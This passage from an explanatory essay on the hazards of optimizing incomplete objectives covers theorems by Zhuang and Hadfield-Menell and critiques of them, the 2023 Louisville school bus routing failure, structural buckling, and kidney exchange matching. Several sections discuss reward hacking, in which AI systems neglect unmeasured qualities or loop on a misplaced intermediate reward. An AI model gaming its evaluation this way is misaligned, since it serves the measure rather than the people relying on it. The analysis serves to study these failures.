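| 0.3 | 0.3 | −2.41 | 1.095 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.56 | 1.384 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.41 | 1.265 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 | 1.095 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 1.031 |

Spending the unused budget on $x$ raises the model value from 0.3 to 0.7 and makes people better off. After that, more $x$ means less $y$. At (0.9, 0.1) the true value is the same as at the start, because $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.3 \times 0.3$, and moving a little more of the budget to $x$ loses nine times as much true value as it adds. The solver still increases $x$, and (0.99, 0.01) is far worse than the start.

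Anyone who tested the model only up to (0.7, 0.3) would have found that higher scores always meant better results. The rule for choosing stays the same, but the extra $x$ comes first from spare budget and later from $y$.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible level, and make four assumptions:

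1. True value is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.
2. The attributes compete. A state is possible only if its total cost is within a limit, and raising any attribute raises the cost.
3. The model's objective rises with each attribute that it includes, but it includes fewer than $L$ of them.
4. The solver moves through possible states and eventually drives the objective as high as it can go.

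Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the solver could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective. That would raise the score, so the process wouldn't have finished.

To show that the final state is bad, they add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for every level of true value $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is closed and bounded, even when the attributes' lower limits are ignored. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than $u$. Under this condition, for any $u$ and any incomplete objective, true value eventually falls to $u$ or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that without compactness, there is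 no such guarantee.

The two goods fit the theorem if you measure each by its logarithm. True value is then their sum, and the budget still forces a trade-off between the goods. The logarithm of $y$ can fall without limit, so true value can too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration fits less well. A recommendation system has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. In their simulation, optimizing any two of the four eventually makes people worse off than at the start, and they say this is because the example meets the theorem's conditions. But squares also grow when an attribute goes below zero, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, which breaks the second assumption. If the objective is revenue plus engagement quality,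 the solver stops with each at about 7.1 and the other two at zero. The loss is therefore limited, with true value at 14.1 instead of a possible 20.

### When the assumptions fail

If the goods don't compete, reducing $y$ doesn't help the solver increase $x$. With a separate budget for each good, it could raise $x$ to 1 and leave $y$ at 0.3, for a true value of −1.20, which is better than anything possible with the shared budget. But $y$ would still be unprotected from side effects, since a plan that destroyed it while producing slightly more $x$ would score higher.

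The omitted good may also rise with the measured one. Suppose each unit of the shared budget spent on $x$ produces $a$ units of $y$ as a by-product. Spending everything on $x$ then leaves $y = a$, and this outcome is better than the start if $a$ is more than 0.09. If $a$ is 0.5 or more, spending everything on $x$ is also the best choice for people, so the omission does no harm.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe a similar effect in AI systems, where effort spent on reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence even if the evaluation covers only one of them. They expect this to reduce the neglect of unmeasured qualities but not end it. How much it helps depends on whether the solver can get the measured quantity without the unmeasured one. If a second method made 1 percent more $x$ from the same budget but no by-product, the solver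 would switch to it, and $y$ would fall to zero. A correlation seen in ordinary situations is therefore weak evidence of safety unless something physically ties the two quantities together.

The loss may also have a limit. With square roots instead of logarithms, going from (0.3, 0.3) to (1, 0) lowers the true value from 1.095 to 1, a loss of about 9 percent. The true value doesn't drop below its starting level until $y$ falls to about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for logarithms. Whether there is a loss at all depends on the starting point. From (0.2, 0.2), where the square roots add up to 0.894, ending with no $y$ raises the true value to 1.

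In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth criticizes the theorem on both of these points. He first notes that it shows harm only if omitted attributes can fall low enough. For instance, if something outside the model kept $y$ at 0.15 or above, the solver would stop at (0.85, 0.15), which is better than the start even with logarithms. He also objects that compactness rules out every measure of value that has a minimum, although optimizing an incomplete objective can still do harm when value has one.

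The example with two goods supports this second objection. The product $xy$ ranks every allocation in the same order as $\log x + \log y$, but it can't fall below zero, so compactness holds for the logarithms and fails for the product. The scale chosen for true value therefore affects whether the outcome counts as arbitrarily bad, but not whether it is worse than the start.

Neth proposes two replacements that depend less on the scale:

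- *Minimal Balance* holds if the truly best state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the incomplete objective then never reaches the best state.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the objective then eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

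With square roots, the two goods satisfy Actual Balance from (0.3, 0.3) but not from (0.2, 0.2), which matches the results above. Actual Balance is the more useful test in practice because people can apply it by comparing the present with a world that has as little as possible of the omitted quantity, often without needing a formula for true value. Neither condition can be used to predict how soon the harm will come.

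### Freezing attributes and changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to prevent the solver from changing any omitted attribute. If $y$ must stay at 0.3, the solver uses the spare budget and stops at (0.7, 0.3), so every gain in its score is also a gain in true value. This remedy is hard to apply when nobody has a list of what the model leaves out.

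The second is to keep changing the objective. At each review, people work out the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is how much true value rises when they spend a little more of the limited resource on it. They then put the most sensitive attributes in the objective. At (0.7, 0.3) the sensitivities are 1.4 for $x$ and 3.3 for $y$, so they would switch the objective from $x$ to $y$. True value then rises until both goods are at 0.5, where people have to stop the solver before it reduces $x$ too far.

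The guarantee holds only if reviews are frequent relative to the speed of change and the solver never lowers an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. Without the second condition, the solver might destroy a lot of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$ before the first review. In the worst case, the only safe choice would then be to switch the solver off immediately.

The combination puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the objective and freezes the rest. If true value is concave and the cost function is convex (roughly, diminishing returns and rising costs), repeating this leads to the best possible state. With only two goods, however, it means putting both in the objective.

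Neth objects mainly that this approach requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and people who could do that wouldn't need an incomplete objective. He suggests a simpler approach, which is to stop when things start getting worse. People then only need to judge whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard if the harm is delayed or has other possible causes.

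### Including everything but weighting it badly

An objective may also include a quantity but give it too little weight. Wang and Huang study an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, some of which the evaluation doesn't measure. They build on a 1991 economics paper by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, the system acts partly on the evaluation and partly on the designer's real goal. If $\lambda$ is the evaluation's share of the system's objective, an unmeasured quality keeps only $1-\lambda$ of its proper weight. It then gets no more effort than it should, and usually less. It may get none if the first bit of effort brings only a limited return.

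Applied to the two goods, this idea gives $\log x$ a weight of 1 and $\log y$ a weight of $1-\lambda$, so the solver allocates a share of $(1-\lambda)/(2-\lambda)$ to $y$. When $\lambda$ is one half, $y$ gets a third of the budget and the true value is −1.50, well above the starting value. The result is worse than the starting value only when $\lambda$ is above 8/9, so in this case even a small remaining weight on $y$ prevents most of the damage.

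Overvaluing a quality in the evaluation doesn't always make a system put too much effort into it, though Wang and Huang also claim that it does. If the evaluation overvalues one quality by 10 percent and another tenfold, the second can draw effort away from the first. Their argument that AI agents with more tools have more unmeasured qualities is stronger. The number of pairs of tools that might interact grows with the square of the number of tools, so unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero.

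Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that optimization can push a quantity to an extreme even when the objective omits nothing people care about. In their model, the objective rises with every attribute that matters to people but may trade one off against another at the wrong rate. The solver then ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, for a bounded set of possible states, any point on this frontier can be the optimum of some such objective. In one example, the objective of a restaurant's AI system rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the optimal plan gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

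They stress that this shows only that such objectives exist, not that anyone is likely to write one. With the two goods, though, it is easy to write one by accident. At the true optimum of (0.5, 0.5), a little more of either good is worth the same amount. A designer who noticed this might choose the objective $x + 0.99y$, which includes both goods and gets their relative value there almost exactly right. But its maximum is at (1, 0), because a linear objective is maximized at a corner, and the 1 percent difference in weight decides which one. The weight on $y$ helped much more when the objective kept the logarithms, so the shape of the formula can matter more than the accuracy of the weights.

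A small misplaced reward can have a similar effect over time. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching a goal earns a large reward $M$, after which the system spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the designer also gives a reward of $M/20$ for an intermediate state on the way to the goal. The system can collect this smaller reward repeatedly by staying there. If $M$ is large and the wait is long enough, staying earns more on average than going on to the goal, so the optimal policy never leaves the intermediate state.

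## The Louisville school bus plan of 2023

On August 9, 2023, the first day of the school year, Louisville, Kentucky, began running school bus routes that an optimization company had designed to need fewer buses. Buses failed to pick up some children that morning, and the last child got off a bus at 9:58 p.m. (Louisville Public Media, 2023). The district then canceled classes for more than a week.

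The school board commissioned an audit from Prismatic Services. The resulting report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, reproduces the spreadsheet in which the district described its problem to the routing company, along with that company's notes. Comparing the two shows how a broad wish for better school transport became a problem about the number of buses.

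### From a better school day to fewer buses

A *route* is one bus's work for a day. It consists of several *runs*, each of which takes a load of students to school or home. If schools start at different times, one bus can make more runs, so the district needs fewer drivers.

Jefferson County Public Schools (JCPS), the Louisville district, ran about 770 bus routes in 2021–22 and was short of drivers. In June 2021 it had hired AlphaRoute, a company that grew out of an MIT project on Boston's school buses, to work out new start times and routes.

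AlphaRoute asked the district for its objectives, constraints and policies. The district wrote that its primary objective was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and gave later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. AlphaRoute's note in response began with "reduce bus count". AlphaRoute then proposed moving the start of most middle and high schools to after 8 a.m. and giving magnet schools, which draw students from across the district, the earliest or latest start times.

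The auditors criticize this note for ignoring crowding and long rides. That is a little unfair, because AlphaRoute set limits on both and tightened the one on crowding. The district also wanted fewer buses. It had hired the company because of the driver shortage, and district staff wrote "un-mirror as needed to reduce bus count" elsewhere in the spreadsheet.

Still, turning an aim into a limit changes what a solver does with it. If the longest allowed ride is 70 minutes, the solver has no reason to prefer a 25-minute ride to a 65-minute one, and it will choose the longer ride if that saves a bus. AlphaRoute told the district that students would bear some of the cost. In January 2023 it emailed a plan for about 570 buses with "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students", but it didn't say how many students this would affect or by how much. The final plan used 567 buses.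 (It looked good on paper. AlphaRoute estimated an average ride of 27 minutes, according to the local television station WDRB.)

### Sixty seconds or thirty

The spreadsheet also contained the numbers that determine how much work a bus can do. The answers below, including the question marks, are the district's and come from the first scenario it gave AlphaRoute.

| Parameter | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
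|---|---|---|
| Seconds per stop | 60? | 30 |
| Extra seconds per student | 10? | 5 |
| Minutes at a school before the next run | probably 5–10 | 5 |
| Arrival before the morning bell, minutes | 15–20? | 5 |
| Arrival before dismissal, minutes | 15–20 ideally, some later | 0 |
| Longest ride, minutes | 60 was the target, since extended | 70, or 90 for magnet students |
| Middle school students per bus | 66, ideally fewer | 60 |
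| High school students per bus | 66, ideally fewer | 55 |

Every change except the last two makes it easier to manage with fewer buses. Take a run with 12 stops and 50 students. The time it spends standing at stops is

$$12 \times 60 + 50 \times 10 = 1{,}220 \text{ seconds}$$

on the district's figures, or about 20 minutes. On AlphaRoute's figures it is

$$12 \times 30 + 50 \times 5 = 610 \text{ seconds},$$

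or about 10 minutes. This run is only slightly larger than average, since the audit's totals work out at roughly ten stops a run and WDRB reported that the plan averaged 46.7 students.

The schedule had about 1,500 morning runs in January 2024, so a difference of ten minutes a run adds up to about 250 hours of bus time each morning. If a bus has about three hours to do its morning work, as the auditors estimate, that is the work of around 80 buses. The true saving would be smaller, because no schedule can use every minute it frees, but the figure gives an idea of how much of the reduction in buses could have come from two numbers in a spreadsheet.

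Neither set of numbers came from measurements. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office* (2024) describes an employee answering "60?" and AlphaRoute going ahead with 30. The audit doesn't include measured loading times, so it doesn't show which figure was closer. AlphaRoute also didn't ask how long students in wheelchairs need to board. Timing students as they boarded could have settled much of this in a few days.

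Many students eat breakfast at school, and the morning arrival time had to allow for this, although the spreadsheet didn't include it. A child who arrives five minutes before the bell has no time to get a meal in the cafeteria and eat it. As long as buses came 15 or 20 minutes early, nobody needed to list breakfast as a requirement.

### Exceptions that became the rule

In 2022–23, the district let buses arrive up to 55 minutes before the morning bell or after dismissal. It offered AlphaRoute several possible limits, including 40 minutes. Some staff told the auditors they believed AlphaRoute knew that 40 minutes was only for exceptional cases. But AlphaRoute treated it as generally acceptable in its January 2023 draft, and the final schedule used it widely.

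A maximum wait doesn't limit how often buses come close to it. Under a 40-minute limit, a bus that comes 40 minutes after dismissal is as acceptable as one waiting at the bell, and it can serve another school in the meantime. To keep such cases rare, the district would have needed another constraint, such as a cap on the share of runs more than 15 minutes late, or a penalty in the objective for each minute that students wait. None of the seven other districts that Prismatic Services surveyed allowed any bus more than 15 minutes after dismissal.

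The schedule also assigned some buses to more than one school with the same bell time. A bus that serves two schools dismissing at 3:20 p.m. has to be late for one of them, even if traffic is perfect. The auditors counted 1,429 cases of a bus serving a particular dismissal time. In 335 of them (23 percent), the bus had to serve at least two schools, and in one case it had to serve five. In the mornings, bus 1332 delivered students to three schools that all started at 7:40. When the auditors watched it, it was leaving the first school at 6:50, 50 minutes before the bell, which was too early even for the 40-minute limit.

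The third way to save buses was un-mirroring. In a *mirrored* system, the afternoon run is the morning run in reverse, so a child has the same bus and the same neighbors both ways. AlphaRoute told the auditors, without giving evidence, that mirroring adds 10 percent to the number of buses. The district had asked to see the savings from un-mirroring in two scenarios, for comparison, and had allowed un-mirroring in the others. The district had always mirrored its runs, but up to 90 percent of those in the final plan differed between morning and afternoon. Drivers had to learn two sets of streets, and a coordinator who added a stop to a morning run often couldn't tell which other bus compound handled that child's afternoon run.

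### What the plan left out

Some of the omissions concerned the walk to the bus. The district had set a maximum distance, but a distance limit doesn't account for conditions along the route. Under the plan, some students had to cross multilane roads without a crosswalk, and others had to walk past business driveways where the sidewalk ended. In *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023), Aaron Schecter, a University of Georgia researcher who hadn't examined AlphaRoute's software, said that long early walks might be "algorithmically correct" but that parents wouldn't want them at 6 a.m.

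Daycare centers caused a similar problem. The plan appears to have treated some of them as home addresses, so that children could be expected to walk between them and a nearby stop. One principal reported that on August 9 a bus let 40 students off half a mile from their daycare. The model could have had the right address and distance, but it had no rule that a bus must take these children to the door.

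The objective also left out mileage, which rose sharply. District buses drove 687,411 miles in December 2022 and 999,211 in December 2023, an increase of 45 percent over the same number of school days. Driving farther is a natural result when the model counts buses and doesn't penalize extra miles. However, AlphaRoute had expected un-mirroring to reduce mileage, and the new routes weren't the only change. More students had a choice of schools, and the plan cut the share of runs involving *depots*, where students change buses, from between 50 and 70 percent before 2023 to less than 20 percent afterwards. The auditors think that depots and un-mirroring affected mileage most, but they couldn't separate the causes.

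Omitting actual ridership was different because it made the plan need more buses. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only in June 2023, after the start times had been set, and the district apparently sent a list of all eligible students, about 62,700. Drivers counted only 51,109 on their buses in December, but the solver had to reserve a seat for everyone on the list, including the nearly one in five who didn't ride. Districts that know their ridership deliberately assign more students to a bus than it can hold. One assigns up to 150 high school students to a single run because most never turn up. Like the foods missing from Stigler's list, the missing ridership data only ruled out better solutions.

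### The first day

Most buses were late on August 9. Among the morning arrivals that GPS recorded, 68 percent came after the bell, and lateness grew as the morning went on:

| School start | Late arrivals |
|---|---|
| 7:40 a.m. | 45% |
| 8:40 a.m. | 74% |
| 9:40 a.m. | 82% |

This is expected when one bus makes several runs in a row with no spare time between them, since a delay on the first run makes the next one late too. Some of these cases may be errors, because the district hadn't set up the GPS boundaries around its schools properly. Buses also ran late under the old system. In the auditors' survey, 77 percent of principals said that in 2022–23 some buses were typically missing at dismissal. By December 2023 the figure was 95 percent.

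Several days before school began, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When staff at one school pointed out that some of its buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, the central office essentially told them to wait and see how the first day went.

### Other causes

A better formulation wouldn't have prevented all of this. The district introduced new start times, new routes and a new school choice plan on the same day. The choice plan let families in West Louisville pick a school near home or one farther away, while students already enrolled could stay where they were. Staff expected the choice plan to require 100 to 125 extra routes, but they don't appear to have told the board. The district had 731 routes at the end of 2022–23, so it would have needed about 830 to 855 under the old methods. The bus plan had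 to replace those with 567.

Drivers were scarce, too. JCPS had 650 at the start of 2022–23 and 50 fewer a year later, a spokesman told Government Technology. With about 600 drivers for 567 buses, the district had roughly one spare driver for every 17 buses to cover absences.

The people most likely to spot bad routes were the last to see them. The transportation director asked to join the planning team months in advance, and district leaders refused. JCPS had originally expected the regular routes in March, but his department's coordinators, who had previously designed the routes by hand, could not study the final routes until mid-July. They then worked 35 days in a row to repair them.

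These causes are hard to separate from the formulation, because the optimistic numbers made it seem possible to do everything at once. If the model had allowed 60 seconds a stop and a 15-minute margin before the bell, the solver would probably have found no plan with 567 buses. The district would then have known months earlier that it had to find drivers, cut services or postpone a reform. Using real ridership might have closed some of the gap. The auditors roughly calculated that 500 buses making three runs each could carry 65,000 students, although they admit that some runs would take too long for this to work.

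### The dispute over the audit

AlphaRoute blamed changes that JCPS made after receiving the routes. It counted about 5,000 added stops and said the district had often failed to allow time for them. Superintendent Marty Pollio agreed about the missing time, saying that the former schedule had "some room for error" and the new one did not.

The auditors replied that staff had added many of these stops to repair the plan. According to the audit, the plan had almost entirely missed two schools, as well as about 1,500 students who were staying at their old schools. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

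Neither account is fully convincing. The auditors' estimates of the necessary repairs add up to 5,018 stops, almost exactly the 5,026 that the district had added, even though nobody could give them a record of why the district added each one. The auditors' total is probably too high, because about 3,000 of those stops come from assuming that each of the 1,500 students needed a separate stop in the morning and another in the afternoon, whereas AlphaRoute's plan averaged 6.5 students a stop. But an AlphaRoute representative told the auditors that the July routes were only meant to be "about 80% complete", which is hard to reconcile with Hanlon's claim that the company had built complete routes for every school.

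In either case, the added stops can explain only part of the lateness. They average about one and a half per run. If each took two minutes, including the detour, they would add about three minutes to the average run, compared with the ten minutes at stake in the loading times. They would have caused longer delays where several fell on the same run or on consecutive runs of one bus.

The two sides also disagree about the delay. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* reports AlphaRoute's claim that it delivered a final product in May and that the district then asked for an entirely new one. Emails support part of this account, showing that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on June 13. Tatia Prieto, who led the audit, answered that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking stop locations.

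Hanlon accused Prismatic Services of a conflict of interest, since it also advises districts on start times and routes. Prieto replied that her firm sells neither algorithms nor routing software. The audit does repeatedly compare Louisville with Anne Arundel County in Maryland, a client of the firm, so those comparisons deserve some caution. The spreadsheet is better evidence, and AlphaRoute's reported objections don't dispute what it contains. (AlphaRoute also told WHAS11 that it had never used artificial intelligence for JCPS, as some reports had claimed. That makes little difference here, because any solver given these numbers would have had the same incentive.)

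According to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*, the district's managers agreed with 16 of the audit's 17 recommendations. They objected to Prieto's claim, made to the board in person, that JCPS was only 17 drivers short and could improve its routes without reducing service. Rob Fulk, the chief operations officer, called the driver figure "patently false" and said that his staff had already trimmed about as much as they could.

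### What the district changed

Shortening the worst routes and reorganizing the depots brought the last drop-off forward to 7:13 p.m. within two weeks. In April 2024 the board cut bus service for magnet students, although the auditors had warned that this would be unfair. An in-house team then redesigned every route, using three main start times.

Jefferson County Public Schools' *Management Response* (2024) describes several changes that directly address the problems of 2023. The routing team was to return to mirrored runs and keep buses within one area of the city where possible. Drivers were to count their passengers at least twice a year. The district also stopped accepting route changes from July 22 until after school began. In WHAS11's *'I think we have improved'*, Pollio said that in hindsight he would have paused route changes in 2023 as well.

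Drivers could also return a week early to test their routes, and on any given day more than half did. About 90 percent of those who answered a survey said their directions were complete and correct, though only a fifth responded. One driver later told WDRB that the year had been "a dream" compared with the one before, and that "We designed our own routes, basically." The new routes also had fewer students to carry because service had been cut, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better planning.

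## Optimal plans that leave no margin for error

Louisville's bus schedule had almost no spare time between runs, and optimizers tend to produce plans like this. *Slack* is the part of a limit that a solution leaves unused, such as idle minutes or spare steel. Keeping slack usually worsens a plan's score, and it has no benefit in the model unless the model includes the delays or defects that slack protects against. A solver will therefore give up slack whenever doing so improves the score.

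The best solution therefore often has several binding constraints at once. The snack bar's cheapest dish exactly met the requirements for vitamin A, vitamin C and fiber. If real vegetables differ slightly from the nutrient tables, and each of the three totals is independently as likely to be too low as too high, the dish meets all three requirements only one time in eight. With ten binding requirements, it would meet them all about one time in a thousand.

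How much the lack of margin matters depends on what happens just past the limit. A dish with slightly too little fiber is still decent, but an overloaded column can collapse, and one canceled operation can stop several others from going ahead.

### Structures that buckle in several ways at once

A slender part under compression can *buckle*, or bend sideways, before the load is high enough to crush the material. Many structures can buckle in more than one way. For example, a thin-walled tube can bow along its whole length, or its wall can wrinkle. With a fixed amount of metal, a wider tube resists bowing better but has a thinner wall, which wrinkles more easily. The strongest tube for its weight bows and wrinkles at the same load, because widening would strengthen a tube that bows first and narrowing would strengthen one that wrinkles first.

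Thompson and Hunt (1974) warned in *Dangers of Structural Optimization* that minimum-weight designs tend to fail in several buckling modes at the same load, which makes them very sensitive to small imperfections. When buckling loads are close together, one kind of buckling can set off another, and the load the structure can carry then falls steeply. A structure whose buckling loads are far apart may keep carrying its load after it begins to buckle.

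Trusses are an extreme case, because an optimized truss may have many members that all reach their buckling loads together. In *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, Peek and Triantafyllidis mention a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at about 40 percent of the load predicted for a perfect dome. They also note that imperfections can reduce the strength of a compressed cylinder by a factor of five or more. These examples show how much strength a real structure can lose compared with a perfect one, but they don't show that optimization caused the loss. A thin cylinder has many buckling loads close together whether or not it was optimized.

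### A column that leans

*On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) works through a very simple case, a column modelled as a rigid bar on a spring with a load pressing down on the top. The designer chooses the column's thickness and the strength of its steel. A naive design makes the buckling load and the crushing load both exactly equal to the load the column has to carry.

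Real columns are never perfectly straight. Suppose that this one leans by a small angle $\theta_0$ before anyone loads it, and by $\theta$ afterwards. The load tips the column over, and the spring pushes back, but less and less strongly as the steel yields. For a column 20 times as tall as it is wide, the two effects balance when the load, as a fraction of the design load, is

$$\lambda = \frac{\tanh\big(80(\theta-\theta_0)\big)}{80\sin\theta}.$$

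The highest value of $\lambda$ over all angles is the most the column can carry, and the table's middle column gives this maximum. The table's right-hand column comes from a fuller version of the model, in which compression uses up some of the steel's strength and leaves less to resist bending.

| Lean before loading | Share of design load carried | Share carried in the fuller model |
|---|---|---|
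| None | 100% | 62% |
| 1 mm per meter | 80% | 55% |
| 5 mm per meter | 55% | 44% |

A lean of 1 millimeter per meter is hard to see, but it removes a fifth of the column's strength even in the simpler model. In the fuller model, even a perfectly straight column fails early, because the naive design accounts for buckling and crushing separately but not for their combined effect.

Small imperfections do disproportionate harm. For a column like this, the lost strength grows roughly with the imperfection to the power of 2/3, a rule that goes back to the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter. A lean one-eighth as large still causes about a quarter of the loss.

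### Putting the imperfection in the calculation

Engineers can deal with this by changing the constraint. Kouhia and colleagues require that a column with a given lean, rather than a perfect one, carry the design load:

$$\lambda_{\text{perfect}}\,\big(1 - S\,\theta_0^{2/3}\big) \ge 1,$$

where $\lambda_{\text{perfect}}$ is the buckling load of a straight column as a fraction of the design load, and $S$ measures how sensitive the design is to imperfections. They then minimize both cost and $S$. In their examples, the best designs always use the weakest steel allowed, which makes the column thick.

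This margin is unusually cheap because they define cost as the strength of the steel times its volume. A column a third thicker than the naive design therefore costs the same if its steel is 44 percent weaker. With a lean of 5 millimeters per meter, the thicker column carries 67 percent of the design load in the fuller model, compared with 44 percent for the naive design. The naive problem therefore had many equally cheap solutions, and the one with no margin against buckling was the lightest. In an aircraft the extra margin would not be free, because the thicker column weighs 78 percent more.

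A large structure can be imperfect in many ways, so the designer also has to choose which imperfections to include. Peek and Triantafyllidis give a method for finding the worst pattern of imperfections in a truss. For small imperfections, they find that bent members and off-center joints do more damage than misplaced joints or members of the wrong length. The engineer David Bushnell collected many examples of these failures in his overview *Shell Buckling*, and later optimized stiffened cylinders with a buckling-shaped imperfection included in the calculation. This protects a design only against imperfections of roughly the size and shape that the designer assumed.

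### Kidney exchanges and planned transplants that never happen

A person who needs a kidney may have a willing donor who isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Surgeons perform all of a swap's operations at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. This limits most programs to two-way and three-way swaps. If one transplant falls through, the whole swap stops. Other exchanges are chains, which start with a donor who has no paired patient. Because each patient in a chain receives a kidney before their donor gives one, the transplants before a failure can often still go ahead.

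Kidney exchange programs regularly run a solver to choose among the possible swaps and chains. *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Manlove and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual objective as the number of planned transplants or something similar, perhaps with priority for children or for people who have waited longest. That objective treats every planned transplant as certain.

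The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which oversees organ transplantation in the United States, runs a kidney exchange that uses a solver to select transplants. Of the transplants selected between October 2010 and November 2012, 93 percent did not take place. *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) reports that about 44 percent of the selected transplants failed for reasons specific to them, such as illness, a kidney from another source, or a final blood test (a *crossmatch*) that showed the donor and recipient were incompatible. Another 49 percent failed only because a different transplant in the same swap or chain had failed.

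Later figures are only slightly better. *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (McElfresh, Curry and colleagues) cites a UNOS estimate that about 85 percent of planned transplants failed in the 2019 fiscal year. *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Gauntt and Toll, 2022) puts the success rate since 2016 at around 10 percent, which suggests a slightly higher failure rate. It counts 366 transplants in the program's first ten years, and half of the matches the program identified were three-way.

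Other countries have done much better. In Britain, 71 percent of the transplants identified between April 2021 and March 2025 went ahead, according to NHSBT's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025). In Canada, larger swaps and chains failed more often. *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach to Two-stage Robust Optimization in Kidney Exchange* (Riascos-Álvarez, Bodur and Aleman, 2023) reports that from 2009 to 2018, half of those with three or fewer transplants succeeded, while 62 percent of those with six failed.

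### When a smaller plan saves more people

Let $p$ be the chance that a planned transplant has no problem of its own, and assume problems are independent. A three-way swap goes ahead only if all three transplants are possible, so it yields $3p^3$ transplants on average. A two-way swap yields $2p^2$. The three-way swap is better when $3p^3 > 2p^2$, that is, when $p > 2/3$.

| Chance $p$ | Two-way swap | Three-way swap |
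|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 2.19 |

Dickerson and colleagues estimate $p$ at about 0.3 for UNOS from the crossmatch results alone, and they consider this optimistic because it ignores every other reason for failure. At that level, a two-way swap yields more than twice as many transplants on average as a three-way swap, though the standard objective scores it lower. The objective overestimates the three-way swap by 2.92 transplants and the two-way swap by 1.82.

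In Britain, $p$ must average at least 0.71, because cancellations that spread through a swap or chain can only lower the overall rate below $p$. Three-way swaps are therefore usually better there. The same objective can be reasonable in one country and bad in another.

Chains have a similar problem. A chain of $k$ transplants yields $p + p^2 + \dots + p^k$ on average, so the later ones add little when $p$ is low. Dickerson and colleagues give an example in which the largest plan has six transplants, in a chain of five and a chain of one. A smaller plan rearranges the same donors into a chain of two and a chain of three, and leaves one patient out. At $p = 0.3$, the plan for six yields 0.73 transplants on average and the plan for five yields 0.81. The smaller plan is better whenever $p$ is below about 0.75, because three of the patients no longer depend on two earlier transplants.

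They also prove that in large random pools where each patient is compatible with only a few donors, some smaller plan almost always beats every plan of the maximum size. The expected gain grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

### What failure-aware matching gained

*Failure-aware matching* considers the same swaps and chains but chooses the set with the highest expected number of transplants. Dickerson and colleagues tested it on data from 161 UNOS match runs between 2010 and 2014, with simulated failures. When every transplant had a 70 percent chance of failing, it raised the expected number of transplants per run from 0.52 to 0.67. In a second test, a quarter of the possible transplants were fairly reliable and the rest were almost certain to fail. With information about which were which included in the solver's input, the average rose from 0.51 to 1.89.

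The smaller gain requires very little information about the failure rate. If the true rate is 70 percent, a solver that assumes any rate from 40 to 90 percent gains about 0.14 transplants per run. The assumed rate mainly has to be on the correct side of one third, the point at which two-way swaps become better than three-way ones. If only 10 percent of transplants fail but the solver assumes 40 percent or more, it rejects good three-way swaps and loses about 0.6 transplants per run.

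The larger gain depends on knowing which transplants are likely to fail. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson, 2018) says that these failure probabilities are extremely difficult to determine, and that this has kept methods that rely on them out of practice. It instead proposes a robust method that needs only a limit on the number of failures. Noisy estimates of the probabilities would also bring back the optimizer's curse, so the increase from 0.51 to 1.89 is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

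### The cost to hard-to-match patients

Some patients are *highly sensitized*, meaning that their antibodies would attack kidneys from most donors. These patients are already less likely to get a transplant through an exchange. In the British scheme, 57 percent of patients in the least sensitized group received a transplant between April 2021 and March 2025, but only 3 of the 96 in the most sensitized group did.

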